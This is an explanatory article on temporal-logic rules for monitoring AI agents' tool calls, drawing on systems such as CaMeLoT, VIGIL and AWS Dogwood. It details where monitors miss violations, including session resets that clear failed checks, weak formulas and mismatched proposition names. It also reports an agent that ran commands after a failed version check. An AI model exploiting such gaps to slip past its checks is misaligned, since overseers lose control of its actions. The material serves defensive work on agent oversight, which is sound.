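S5 forbids isolation only in the state right after the scan, so the rule's author has to know what counts as a state. Any other tool call in between satisfies S5, and so does an `if`, because the model represents it as a branching state. If a plan scans the attachments and then isolates the computer inside a conditional, S5 holds even though isolation is the agent's next action.

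Nikolaou and colleagues made one unsafe variant of the plan for each of the seven rules, and CaMeLoT rejected them all. A simplified version of CaMeL, the defence that CaMeLoT extends, rejected only the variant that passed an untrusted address to a blocking tool. The researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison mainly confirms that CaMeLoT's checker works as intended on short plans.

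A model that leaves out the conditions still includes every path the real plan can take, so a rule that uses only A, like S2, holds on the real plan if it holds on the model. `EF handover` can hold on the model and still fail on the real plan. For example, if a plan hands over only when an amount is both above $500 and below $100, the model has a path to the handover but the real plan does not.

### Would a linear logic have been enough?

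Nikolaou and colleagues remark that a linear logic would have sufficed for the examples in their paper. This is true of the seven security rules, which use only the quantifier A. Deleting every A from any of them gives an equivalent LTL formula. For instance, S5 becomes `G(scan → X ¬isolate)`.

The remark does not cover the whole paper, because CaMeLoT can also derive formulas from a user's request, and two of the ten templates it uses for this contain E. One is `EF a`, which means that some run reaches a. An LTL checker can handle this indirectly by testing `G ¬a` and reversing the answer. The other is `AG(a → EF b)`, which means that b remains possible after a. This template needs CTL for the same reason as the handover rule. A plan that calls a and then either calls b or stops satisfies the formula, but deleting the branch to b makes it false, and deleting a branch cannot make an LTL formula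 false. Two of the 20 test cases for derived formulas use this template, and another four use `EF a`.

Their worked example of this template shows a different problem. A user asks the agent to check the transaction history and, "if something looks suspicious, update the password". CaMeLoT turns this into `AG(read_history → EF update_password)`. Here is how four possible plans fare:

| After reading the history, the plan updates the password | Formula | Instruction |
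|---|---|---|
| if something looks suspicious | true | obeyed |
| if nothing looks suspicious | true | broken |
| in every case | true | obeyed, but with needless updates |
| never | false | broken |

The formula catches the plan that never updates the password, which is useful if an attacker has told the agent to stop early. But neither it nor any other formula over the same propositions can distinguish the first two plans, because their models are identical once CaMeLoT has dropped the conditions. If any check of the history might turn up something suspicious, every plan that obeys the instruction satisfies the formula, but the second plan satisfies it without obeying the instruction.

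A closer translation needs a proposition `suspicious`, which is true on the branch where the agent has found something suspicious. The rule is then `AG(suspicious → AF update_password)`, a response rule with an LTL equivalent, so the instruction doesn't need CTL. The earlier translation used E because the model had no way to represent the condition.

### Matching values between events

The bank's refund rule requires a supervisor to approve the specific charge being refunded. Neither LTL nor CTL can compare charge numbers, so ordinary code has to compute `charge_approved`. The bank cannot define separate propositions for each charge instead, because it does not know the charge numbers in advance.

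CaMeLoT's rules have the same gap. Nikolaou and colleagues introduce the approval policy with a formula that specifies which computer the approval is for. S2 omits this, so it allows a plan to request approval for one computer and isolate another.

First-order temporal logic adds variables and the quantifier ∀ ("for every"). With c for the charge and x for the amount, the refund rule becomes:

`∀c ∀x G((refund(c, x) ∧ x > 500) → O approved(c))`

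*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a logic of this kind to check the tool calls of AI agents. Its program collects the relevant values from a trace, substitutes each one for the variable and checks the resulting formulas separately. Each nested quantifier multiplies the number of formulas, so a trace with 40 charge numbers and 40 different amounts gives 1,600 copies of the refund formula. The same method can check that every file name or number in an agent's final answer appeared in some tool result.

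### Time windows and running totals

LTL can count steps, but steps need not take equal amounts of time. Even with one position per second, "resolved or escalated within 30 days" would need nearly 2.6 million nested X operators. Metric temporal logic attaches a time limit to the operator instead:

`G(opened → F≤30d(resolved ∨ escalated))`

Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for agents' tool calls, lets a rule combine time windows with value matching. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example rule that permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came back within the previous hour. In the notation used here, that is `∀s ∀n G(sell(s, n) → O≤1h approved(s, n))`. The bank could write its refund rule this way, with a charge number in place of the stock. But Dogwood's history covers a single session, so an approval the supervisor gave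 in another session would not count.

Dogwood can also add up amounts, which LTL cannot do. A daily limit on transfers might read `G(transfer → sum≤24h(amount) ≤ 5000)`. Whoever writes the rule must decide whether it adds up requests or completed transfers. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the requests arrive, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third is refused. In either case, the total resets when the agent starts a new session.

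Checking such rules requires a stored event log with trustworthy timestamps, and InfoQ reports that evaluation time can grow with the log's length. AWS allows at most three temporal operators per policy and windows of at most 24 hours, which are too short for the 30-day deadline. Dogwood does not yet support duties about what must eventually happen, though they are on its roadmap. Reviewers also cannot analyse Dogwood's temporal conditions with the tools AWS has for policies written in Cedar, its older language for judging one request at a time.

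### Probabilities

A language model may act differently when it faces the same situation twice, so a bank might accept a rule that usually holds. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "on every path" with a minimum probability. (Benerecetti and colleagues use the same abbreviation for CTL with past operators.) The following formula, required in every state, says that an open dispute has at least a 95% chance of being dealt with:

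`opened → P≥0.95[F(resolved ∨ escalated)]`

To check it, the bank needs a model with a probability on each step. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a prototype that learns such a model while an agent works. The prototype logs each step, estimates probabilities from how often each outcome occurs, and passes the model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. For an agent that repairs software, one query is for the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix.

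The prototype periodically rechecks the whole model as it learns, and Koohestani expects this to add substantial overhead for complex agents. Developers must also define the states by hand. The accuracy of the resulting probability depends on the learned model, which may lack paths that the agent has yet to take. If the bank only wants to know what share of past disputes were dealt with, it can check the LTL formula on each recorded run and count the results.

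### What an agent can bring about

`EF handover` is true if some path leads to a handover, even if that path needs other people to cooperate. Suppose the agent can ask for a handover or carry on, and the person on duty can accept or decline. A handover happens only if the agent asks and the person accepts, so `EF handover` is true even though the agent cannot bring about a handover by itself.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express the difference. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) sets out its syntax and semantics. `⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p` means that the group A has a strategy that eventually makes p true, whatever everyone else does. In the example, `⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F handover` is false because the person may keep declining, and `⟨⟨person⟩⟩F handover` is false because the agent may never ask. `⟨⟨agent, person⟩⟩F handover`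 is true. A bank that wants the agent to be able to reach a person without anyone else's cooperation needs `⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F handover` to hold in every state.

The model has to list every participant's possible actions and the result of each combination. A single state with ten participants and three actions each has 59,049 combinations. The semantics also lets a strategy depend on the full history of states, so it assumes that the agent can see everything in the model, including whether a colleague is free.

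### Choosing a logic

| Kind of rule | Example | Logic | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| order, response or prohibition | no transfer until identity is verified | LTL (often CTL too) | a recorded run, a plan or a model |
| stable for good from some point on | the service eventually stays up | LTL | a model with endless runs |
| something stays possible | the agent can always hand over | CTL | a plan or model with branches |
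| the same value in two events | approval for that charge | first-order | logged values |
| deadline or time window | escalated within 30 days | metric | reliable timestamps |
| running total | at most $5,000 a day | first-order metric with sums | a stored event log |
| minimum probability | 95% chance that a dispute is dealt with | PCTL | a model with probabilities |
| ability despite others' choices | the agent can reach a person unaided | ATL | a model of every participant's actions |

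## How are the words of a rule tied to events that the system records?

Every formula so far has used propositions that somebody had already defined. *Grounding* means deciding which recorded events and values make a proposition such as `charge_approved` true. It can be wrong even when every operator in the formula is right. The bank's refund rule would have the same fault as CaMeLoT's rule S2 if `charge_approved` became true when the agent asked for approval, regardless of the supervisor's answer.

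Some grounding mistakes are easier to notice than others. If the bank's programmer misspells the log's name for a successful identity check, `verified` is never true, so the monitor blocks every transfer and customers soon complain. But if the programmer misspells the name of the transfer tool, `transfer` is never true, so `G(transfer → O verified)` holds on every run and the monitor never reports anything. VIGIL, the agent monitor built by Li and colleagues, guards against names that don't match the log by restricting the language model that drafts its rules to the actions, argument names and values that appear in the run. It also reports any clause that it cannot ground.

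### Attempt or successful outcome

"Verified" could mean that the agent called the verification tool, that the tool ran, or that it found a match. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a guide to writing rules in Dogwood, describes three kinds of event that help to separate these meanings:

- A **request** event records a call that the policy engine has authorised, with the call's inputs.
- A **response** event records that the tool returned successfully, with the inputs and outputs.
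- An **error** event records that the engine denied the call or that the tool returned an error.

The bank's `verified` requires a match, so it has to depend on the tool's output as well as on whether the call returned successfully, because a call that returns "no match" has also returned successfully. AWS's rule for share sales likewise counts an approval only if the approval tool's output has `approved` set to true.

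Li and colleagues found a real case in agent instructions from the software company Databricks. The instructions tell the agent to stop if the company's command-line tool is missing or out of date. In the recorded run, the agent checked the version, did not get the required answer, and ran the commands anyway. The formula `G(command → O version_checked)` would accept that run because the agent had checked the version. The rule needs a proposition that is true only when the check confirms a recent enough version.

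For the bank, the choices might be:

| Proposition | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `transfer` | request | the monitor has to decide before the money moves |
| `verified` | response with a match in the output | a failed check must not unlock transfers |
| `opened` | response | if the call failed, there is no dispute to resolve |
| `resolved`, `escalated` | response | a failed attempt leaves the dispute open |

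The same word may need to be tied to a different event in another rule. Suppose the bank forbids a second transfer within a minute of the last one. AWS warns that the history already includes the current request when the engine evaluates the rule. If the rule checks for an earlier transfer *request*, it matches the current one and blocks every transfer. Checking for a transfer *response* avoids this but, as with the daily limit on transfers, lets through several requests made at once.

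An error event can mean either that the engine denied a request or that the request failed for technical reasons, and a bank may want to treat these differently. One of AWS's example rules blocks transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a balance lookup. The same rule would also block them after a lookup that failed for technical reasons.

### Which account, charge or session

`G(transfer → O verified)` does not specify whose identity or whose account. If a caller passes the identity check and then asks to move money out of a relative's account, the run satisfies the formula. A closer translation uses a variable, with a for the account that the money leaves:

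`∀a G(transfer(a) → O owner_verified(a))`

The log may have no single event that establishes `owner_verified(a)`, because the verification tool may take a customer number and the transfer tool an account number. Another event then has to link the two numbers. In AWS's examples, the balance tool takes a customer number and returns an account number. One rule permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier balance lookup returned, which prevents the agent from transferring money to an account number it made up.

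A policy writer can easily compare the wrong fields. Another of AWS's examples permits a balance lookup for a customer only after two transfers to that customer's account. The rule compares the transfer's `toAccount` field with the lookup's `customerId` field. This works only if the bank uses the same string to identify a customer and that customer's account. Otherwise, the fields never match, and the engine refuses every lookup.

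Counting raises a similar problem. If the bank required two supervisors to approve very large refunds, counting approval events would not be enough, because Dogwood's count does not distinguish approvals by two supervisors from two approvals by one.

The author also has to choose how much history counts. Dogwood uses only the history of the current session, and AWS lets the caller start a new session by supplying a new ID. Starting a new session is harmless under the transfer rule, since the customer only has to verify again. But it creates a loophole in a rule such as "no transfers after a failed identity check", because the new session contains no failed check. AWS also ends open sessions whenever somebody adds or changes a temporal policy, so customers have to verify again and earlier failed checks no longer count.

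### A motion estimate that nobody validated

In an example from Li and colleagues, every tool call looks correct but the agent has validated the wrong thing. The agent processes video from a car's dashboard camera and produces a mask, a file that marks the moving objects in the scene. The car's planner uses the mask to avoid them. Since the camera moves with the car, the agent first estimates the camera's own motion, M. It then uses M to warp the previous frame so that it lines up with the current one, and whatever still differs between the frames must be moving independently. Slightly simplified, the run is:

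| Position | Event | Artifact involved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sample the video at 6 frames per second | frames |
| 1 | estimate the camera's motion | M (output) |
| 2 | warp the previous frame | M (input) |
| 3 | write the mask | mask (output) |
| 4 | run the validation tool | mask (input) |
| 5 | hand over the mask | mask (input) |

The run obeys three of the four rules in the policy. The sampling rate is right, the mask comes after motion compensation, and the agent validates the output before handing it over. The fourth rule is that an artifact requiring validation must be validated before a later step uses it. The run breaks this rule because the agent never validated M. The mask passes its check because the file has the right format, but if M is wrong, the mask may show a pedestrian as part of the background.

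The fourth rule needs a variable shared by two events:

`∀x G((needs_validation(x) ∧ use(x)) → O validated(x))`

At position 2, `use(M)` is true, but the agent has not validated M at that position or earlier, so the formula fails for x = M. In the log, the warping tool receives M as its `transform` argument, while the validation tool receives the item it checks as `target`. VIGIL's version of the rule requires these two fields to hold the same value. The monitor can then block the warping step and report it as the cause.

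Without the variable, the rule becomes `G(use → O validated)`. This formula also fails on the run above, but only because the agent had validated nothing by position 2. If it had validated the list of sampled frames first, `O validated` would be true from then on, and the formula would hold even though M was unchecked. The same would happen if the agent processed a second video after validating the first one's mask. When Li and colleagues removed argument values from VIGIL's events, the share of violations it caught fell by 32 percentage points.

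Matching values can fail when the same thing is written in different ways. VIGIL treats different strings as different things, so an approval for charge `47` does not cover a refund of charge `0047` unless other code first converts them to a common form. Matching can also wrongly succeed when a name stays the same but the contents change. If the agent overwrites a file after validating it, the file name still matches.

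### One proposition or several

A translation should show as much of a sentence's logical structure as possible. Danso and colleagues give the example "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute", which should become `¬p ∧ ¬q`, where `p` means that Mary will join the team and `q` means that she will play the flute. Several of the language models they tested turned the whole sentence into a single proposition, especially when the prompt was short.

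Suppose the bank forbids transfers from an account that is frozen or has an open fraud alert. An author could write `G(transfer → ¬blocked)` or `G(transfer → (¬frozen ∧ ¬fraud_alert))`. The two give the same verdicts if the code behind `blocked` is correct. But the first hides the "or", as `dealt_with` would in the dispute rule. If another rule uses `frozen`, a checker treats `frozen` and `blocked` as unrelated and cannot detect a conflict between the two rules. Danso and colleagues add that an analysis may be impossible if the formula uses broader concepts than the model of the system. If the bank's log records freezes and fraud alerts but not "blocked", somebody has to define it.

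An author can split a phrase only so far. `big_refund`, for instance, has to include the comparison with $500. Losing part of the phrase is worse. In one of VIGIL's false alarms, the original rule covered *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model that drafted the formal version left out "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for rescheduling a single event.

### The tool's name or its effect

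The simplest definition makes `transfer` true whenever the agent calls the tool named `transfer_funds`. But the bank is concerned with money leaving an account, and if it later gives the agent a tool for scheduling payments, the formula won't cover that tool. The bank could instead define `transfer` as a call to any tool on a list of those that move money, but somebody would then have to update the list whenever the tools change.

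A tool's name can also be too broad. A tool called `update_account` might correct a phone number or raise the daily transfer limit, so checking a rule about limits requires the call's arguments as well as the tool's name.

Tying a rule's words to recorded events is harder when an agent can run shell commands, because it can then do the same thing in many ways. Li and colleagues point out that reading a file may appear in the log as a shell command, a call to a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request. VIGIL converts all three into one kind of event, with an action, named arguments, a success or error status and an excerpt of the output. The conversion relies on a small catalogue of common commands and on code that analyses scripts, so a rule may not be applied to an unfamiliar command that it should cover.

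### How much of the error comes from grounding?

English, Walker and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing datasets in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* and found that most tests of automatic translation do not measure grounding. Their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, separates three steps. Lifting replaces the phrases that describe events with placeholders, as in "eventually prop1". Translation turns the resulting sentence into a formula. Grounding replaces each placeholder with an action and its objects, so that "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" becomes `search(wine_glass)`. The benchmark has three invented settings. Each sentence comes with one trace that satisfies the correct formula and one that violates it.

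The table shows results for NL2TL, a translation system, combined with the best available method for each of the other steps. The middle column gives the best grounding result from any of the language models tested.

| Setting | Formulas correct with placeholders | Propositions grounded correctly | Accuracy with all steps combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 100% | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Traffic lights | 100% | 69.5% | 60.1% |
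| Warehouse | 100% | 34.4% | 46.2% |

The last column probably overstates accuracy. In the warehouse setting, no model grounded all of a sentence's propositions correctly more than 13% of the time, so it is very unlikely that 46.2% of the complete formulas were exactly right. The same percentage of formulas gave the right verdict on both sample traces, which a partly wrong formula can also do.

The warehouse sentences are difficult because they often use different words from the system's names, such as "long chair" for `bench`. The language models were also small and are now old, such as GPT-4.1 mini, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they show that a model can score perfectly on operators and still do poorly at grounding.

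A follow-up paper, *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), gives the model a list of the system's actions and objects, sorted by type. The model first chooses the action, then chooses only among objects that the action can take. On the warehouse sentences, 95% of its complete formulas were correct, compared with 39% for Lang2LTL, an earlier system that also does grounding. Lang2LTL's formulas were all correct with placeholders. Choosing the action was easy, since each setting had at most seven. Most of the remaining errors came from choosing among dozens of objects. The researchers tested GinSign only on their own benchmark, where every phrase has one correct match. A bank has few tools, but whoever writes its rule must also decide whether "approved" refers to a request or a result, which a list of names does not settle.

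Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, gave translation systems a definition of each proposition along with the requirement. General-purpose language models still often used names that did not match the definitions, or invented new propositions. Quansah and Bonnah call these errors the models' main failure but do not report how often they happened. Removing the definitions cut their own trained system's share of correct formulas from 27.8% to 19.3%. Of 100 wrong formulas from this system that they examined by hand, about a quarter had grounding errors such as a wrong, missing or invented proposition, while 69 had operators with the wrong scope or confused one temporal operator with another.

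Danso and colleagues compared supplied with inferred propositions directly, using Claude 4.5 on 56 security requirements about matters such as logging in again and session validity. The table gives the share of scored formulas that were equivalent to the reference formula:

| Prompt | Propositions supplied | Propositions inferred |
|---|---|---|
| instructions only | 53.1% | 47.2% |
| instructions, then one self-revision | 59.4% | 40.0% |
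| instructions with three examples | 37.5% | 44.4% |

Danso and colleagues conclude that supplying propositions helps more with security rules, where they report a gain of 6 to 19 points, than with general ones, where they report 1 to 2. Those ranges leave out the prompt with examples, which gave the opposite result on the security rules. The scores also exclude formulas that the checker could not compare with the reference, which leaves only 32 formulas with supplied propositions and 35 or 36 with inferred ones. When the prompt contained only instructions, the model got 17 formulas right whether the propositions were supplied or inferred.

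The experiment also leaves out part of the difficulty, because the researchers matched the inferred propositions to the reference by hand before scoring. A monitor runs without this manual matching, so its verdicts are worthless if a proposition's name does not match the log. Operators with the wrong scope were still the main source of error in both conditions, so supplying the propositions does not make a draft reliable.

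### What the record leaves out

A rule can't be checked if the system never records the relevant behaviour as an event, whichever propositions are chosen. In one run that VIGIL missed, the policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script, `secure_archive.py`, that wrote the archive and immediately deleted the original. VIGIL logged only one event, the call to the script. Recording the state of the computer after each tool call, as Fu and colleagues do, would show that the original was gone, but not whether a check had come first.

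Sometimes the missing fact is stored in another system. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study actions that look valid and that the user requested, but that break a policy because of something the agent cannot see. In their benchmark, the tools return ordinary business data without the information the policy depends on. A bank that forbids transfers to accounts on a fraud list has this problem if the list is in a separate database. The monitor can check the rule only if other code looks up the account before each transfer and adds the result to the trace.

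Other facts are in the conversation. For the rule "every complaint is escalated", no tool call marks when a customer complains, so the bank might use a language model to decide when `complaint` is true. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, call such a component a labelling function. They prove that their monitor's firm verdicts are correct, but the proof assumes that the labelling function never assigns a wrong proposition or misses a relevant one. If the bank's classifier misses a complaint, `G(complaint → F escalated)` does not require an escalation for it, and the monitor reports no violation.

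A classifier with an independent 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a 100-step conversation. Past-time operators can make the effect of a single mistake last. For example, if the classifier wrongly marks a customer as verified, `O verified` stays true and permits every later transfer. False alarms can last too, because the verdict of the basic monitor that Alamdari and colleagues describe stays at "violated" once it gets there, so they also offer one that resets after each violation and keeps checking. The bank can limit the damage by taking `verified` from the verification tool's result and using a classifier only for words like "complaint" that no tool event captures.

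## Which wordings are most often mistranslated?

A formula can misstate its rule even when every proposition is tied to the right event, because everyday words about time have several meanings. If a rule requires an identity check before a transfer, "before" doesn't specify whether one check covers one transfer or all of them. Similarly, "until" doesn't specify whether the awaited event has to happen. To tell two candidate formulas apart, a reviewer can look for a *distinguishing trace*, a short run that satisfies one but not the other.

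A formula stronger than its rule rejects some behaviour the bank would allow, so a monitor blocks a legitimate transfer or a plan checker sends back a good plan. A formula weaker than its rule accepts some behaviour the bank would forbid, so violations go through without an alarm. The bank usually hears of the first error because customers and staff complain. The second can last for years, because the reports look the same as they would if the agent obeyed the rule.

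### "Before": one check, or one for each transfer?

"No transfer until identity is verified" has at least four readings. In the table, "verify" means the identity check returns a match. The run with neither a transfer nor a verification might be a customer asking about opening hours.

| Reading | Formula | neither event | verify, look up balance, transfer | verify, transfer, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
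| one check covers all later transfers | `G(transfer → O verified)` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| each transfer needs a fresh check | `G(transfer → Y(¬transfer S verified))` | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| the check comes one step before | `G(transfer → Y verified)` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| a check must also take place | `¬transfer U verified` | rejects | accepts | accepts |

All four formulas reject a transfer with no verification before it, so testing them on that obvious violation would not separate them.

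Here is the fresh-check formula on the last run:

| Position | Event | `transfer` | `¬transfer S verified` | `Y(¬transfer S verified)` | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | verify | F | T | F | T |
| 1 | transfer | T | F | T | T |
| 2 | transfer | T | F | F | F |

The fourth column means "verified, with no transfer since". It is true at position 0 and false from position 1, where the first transfer happens. Y takes the value from the previous position, so the first transfer is allowed and the second is not. Without Y, the formula would reject the first transfer too, because `¬transfer` is false at any position where a transfer happens.

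If the bank means that each transfer needs a fresh check, `¬transfer U verified` is the wrong formula. It rejects a conversation about opening hours because no verification ever takes place, and it accepts a second transfer made without a new check.

Published tools differ on what "before" means. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines a "Before" rule for AI agents that holds if the earlier tool call happened at least once. The fresh-check formula, which requires a new check before each action, is a standard template in Declare, a collection of LTLf formulas for business processes. Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025) list it as "alternate precedence" in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*.

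One identity check is enough according to the bank's record, since a match lasts until the end of the conversation. A fresh check looks more suitable for refunds, because one approval should not cover any number of them, but the fresh-check formula can reject a refund that was approved. If a supervisor approves refunds for charges A and B and the agent then pays both, the run is "approve, approve, refund, refund", and the formula rejects the second refund.

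Matching the approval to the charge avoids this. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tool calls, has a similar rule for a shop, where the customer must have confirmed the exact exchange the agent is about to make. Matching alone would still let the agent refund charge A twice on one approval, so the bank would also need a limit of one refund per charge.

### "Until": does the awaited event have to come?

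Nikolaou and colleagues chose the wrong "until" in the first of the seven rules for their security agent. Nikolaou and colleagues describe rule S1 as "Confirm host before isolation", where the host is the affected computer. With shortened names, their formula is:

`A[¬isolate U host_confirmed]`

A plan that reads an alert, finds it harmless and closes the case neither confirms nor isolates anything. It complies with the description but violates the formula, because the strong until requires a confirmation on every path. The plan would satisfy the formula if it used a weak until instead.

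The slip in S1 has no effect within their rule set, because rule S3 requires every plan to isolate a computer. A plan that must isolate a computer, but may not do so before a confirmation, must also include a confirmation, so the strong and weak versions of S1 give the same result. But S3 is too strict for the task that Nikolaou and colleagues describe, in which the agent may resolve a case as a false alarm. One of their test plans, produced by a request they wrote to elicit a bad plan, assumes a false alarm and never isolates the computer, so S3 rejects it. If a security team dropped S3 to allow for false alarms, S1 would still reject plans that close a case without confirming the host.

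A formula that is too strong can also change what the agent does. When a plan fails, CaMeLoT prompts the language model to repair it. The obvious repair for S1 adds a needless confirmation, and the obvious repair for S3 disconnects a healthy computer from the network.

A runtime monitor would not reveal the difference between U and W. Until a run ends, the missing verification could still happen, so the monitor gives both formulas the same verdict at every step. The bank could use the strong version in a monitor for years and notice the mistake only when it used the same formula to check plans or score finished conversations.

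Wordings that most readers would treat as the same can also produce formulas with different meanings. When CaMeLoT extracts rules from a user's request, the language model picks from a list of templates. The template for "b is allowed only after a" becomes `AG(b → a_called)`, while the one for "b is forbidden until a occurs" becomes a strong until. A plan that calls neither tool passes the first and fails the second, so the model's choice of template decides whether a is compulsory. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) avoids this problem for the rule "Refund only after a policy check" by using the weak until, written out in full as `(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund`.

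"Until" can also leave unclear whether the first condition has to stop once the second is met. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two sentences about a robot, one saying that it won't leave the dock until its battery is full and the other that its motor is on until it reaches the destination. Staying in the dock with a full battery doesn't break the first rule, but keeping the motor on at the destination probably breaks the second. A bank's rule that an account stays frozen until the customer is verified could be translated as `frozen U verified` or `frozen U (verified ∧ ¬frozen)`. If the customer is verified and the account stays frozen, the run satisfies only the first formula.

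### "After", "when" and "immediately"

The rule "After a failed identity check, the agent hands over" could mean `G(failed → X handover)` or `G(failed → F handover)`. The run "failed check, balance lookup, handover" satisfies only the second.

Practitioners disagree about the timing that some conditional words imply. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) showed 12 conditional sentences to 104 practitioners, nearly all of them in Germany. For each sentence, the practitioners chose whether the consequence happens at the same time as the condition, immediately afterwards or at some later point, or whether the order is irrelevant. They largely agreed that "while" means the same time, but were split on whether "after" means immediately or later. They did not clearly agree on "when". For one sentence using that word, 34 people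 chose the same time, 43 immediately afterwards and 19 some later point.

"Immediately" seems to translate to the operator X, but X refers to the next position in the trace, and what that position holds depends on what the system logs. Dantas and colleagues use `G(tool_call → X verify_output)` to require that an agent verify the output immediately after each tool call. If the trace records calls and returns separately, as the bank's does, the next position holds the return, so an agent violates the formula even if it verifies as promptly as it can. The problem is worse if the agent verifies by calling a tool. That call must also be verified, and so on, so no finite run with a tool call can satisfy the formula.

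Engineering software has the same difficulty. *Defining and executing temporal constraints for evaluating engineering artifact compliance* (2023) describes a checker in which any change to a property creates a new point in time, so an unrelated change can separate two events that the rule's author considered adjacent. To avoid this, the paper requires the second condition to become true before the first stops being true.

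The bank could instead name what must not happen in between. `G(failed → (¬transfer U handover))` allows a balance lookup between the failed check and the handover but no transfer. LEANGUARD's "previous" operator similarly refers to the preceding *relevant* event. If "immediately" means "within a minute", the rule needs a clock and metric temporal logic.

X can also miss a violation at the start of a run. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists a Declare template for "every occurrence of B is immediately preceded by A", with the formula `G(X B → A)`. Suppose the bank uses it to require a verification immediately before each transfer. If the conversation opens with a transfer, the formula doesn't check that transfer, because no position comes before it, and so accepts the run. `G(transfer → Y verified)` rejects the run because `Y verified` is false at position 0.

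### "If", "only if" and "unless"

"The agent pays the refund if a supervisor approves" becomes `G(approved → F refund)`. With "only if", the rule becomes `G(refund → O approved)`. An approval with no refund breaks the first formula, and a refund with no approval breaks the second.

In ordinary English, "if" often means "if and only if". Fischbach and colleagues asked readers what happens when the condition does not occur. Of the 1,248 answers, 51% were that the sentence does not define this, and 46.9% were that the consequence does not occur either. A translator who picks either reading will therefore disagree with roughly half of these readers. Readers were divided even on familiar subject matter. For sentences about an automatic car door, 54.3% of answers treated the condition as necessary as well.

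The formula that Fischbach and colleagues propose for this stricter reading is too strong. Their example is a system that shows an error message if it detects an error. To express that no message appears otherwise, they add `G(¬error → ¬F message)`. Suppose nothing happens at position 0, an error occurs at position 1 and the message appears at position 2. The formula rejects this run even though the system behaved correctly, because position 0 has no error but a message comes later. `G(message → O error)` accepts the run and still forbids a message with no error before it. The mistake doesn't affect the survey's results, because the practitioners answered in plain words.

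"Unless" is ambiguous in a similar way. "The agent escalates every dispute unless the customer withdraws it" could be translated as `G(opened → F(escalated ∨ withdrawn))`. This formula accepts a run in which the customer opens a dispute and withdraws it, and the agent then escalates it anyway. A bank that wants a withdrawal to rule out escalation has to add `G(withdrawn → G ¬escalated)`.

"No transfers unless a supervisor lifts the block" can be mistranslated as `¬transfer W lifted`, because logicians often call W, the weak until operator, "unless". W imposes nothing further once `lifted` has been true, so the formula allows a transfer after the block has been lifted and then reimposed. If blocks can be reimposed, the rule needs `G(transfer → (¬reimposed S lifted))`, which says that whenever a transfer happens, the block has been lifted and not reimposed since.

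### "Eventually" in a run that ends

"The dispute is eventually settled" can mean that it is settled at some point, `F settled`, or that it ends up settled, `F G settled`. Here `settled` is true for as long as the dispute remains settled. If the agent settles a dispute but the customer reopens it, and the case file closes while it is still open, the run satisfies `F settled` but not `F G settled`. On a finite run, `F G settled` is true exactly when `settled` is true at the last position.

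The meaning of a formula about the end of a run also depends on how the checker handles that end. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, by Bauer and Haslum, discusses a common convention in automated planning of repeating a finite run's last state forever. This works for lasting facts such as `settled` but not for events, because a conversation that ends with one refund request becomes one with endless refund requests. `G(refund → ¬X refund)`, the correct LTLf formula for "no two refund requests in a row", would then reject a run whose only refund request is in its last state.

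### A missing "always"

Without its G, the transfer formula is `transfer → O verified`, which applies only to position 0. Any conversation that doesn't start with a transfer satisfies it, including "look up balance, transfer".

Translators can also omit a G inside a formula. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* includes the rule that a customer's file may not change after an anti-money-laundering check, written as `G(check → G ¬modify)`. Without the inner G, the formula forbids a change only at the same position as the check. In a trace with one event per position, a check and a change can't share a position, so no run can violate the formula.

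### How often people make these mistakes

Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake when people wrote LTL formulas in the study *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed an error in the introduction to LTL.

In the first of four rounds, 90 students wrote and answered practice questions, which informed the design of the later surveys. Those surveys went to 57 students, 29 researchers with experience of LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The participants translated English into formulas, described formulas in English, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. The questions were about simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

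*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports five later surveys, three of which compared LTL with LTLf. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies.

| Group | Writing formulas | Describing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |
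| *Later study, LTL and LTLf* | | |
| 22 students | 21% | 16% |
| 18 students | 25% | 16% |
| 24 people, mostly researchers at an LTLf symposium | 34% | 20% |
| *Later study, LTL only* | | |
| 31 beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% |
| 24 students on the same course, after it | 63% | 39% |

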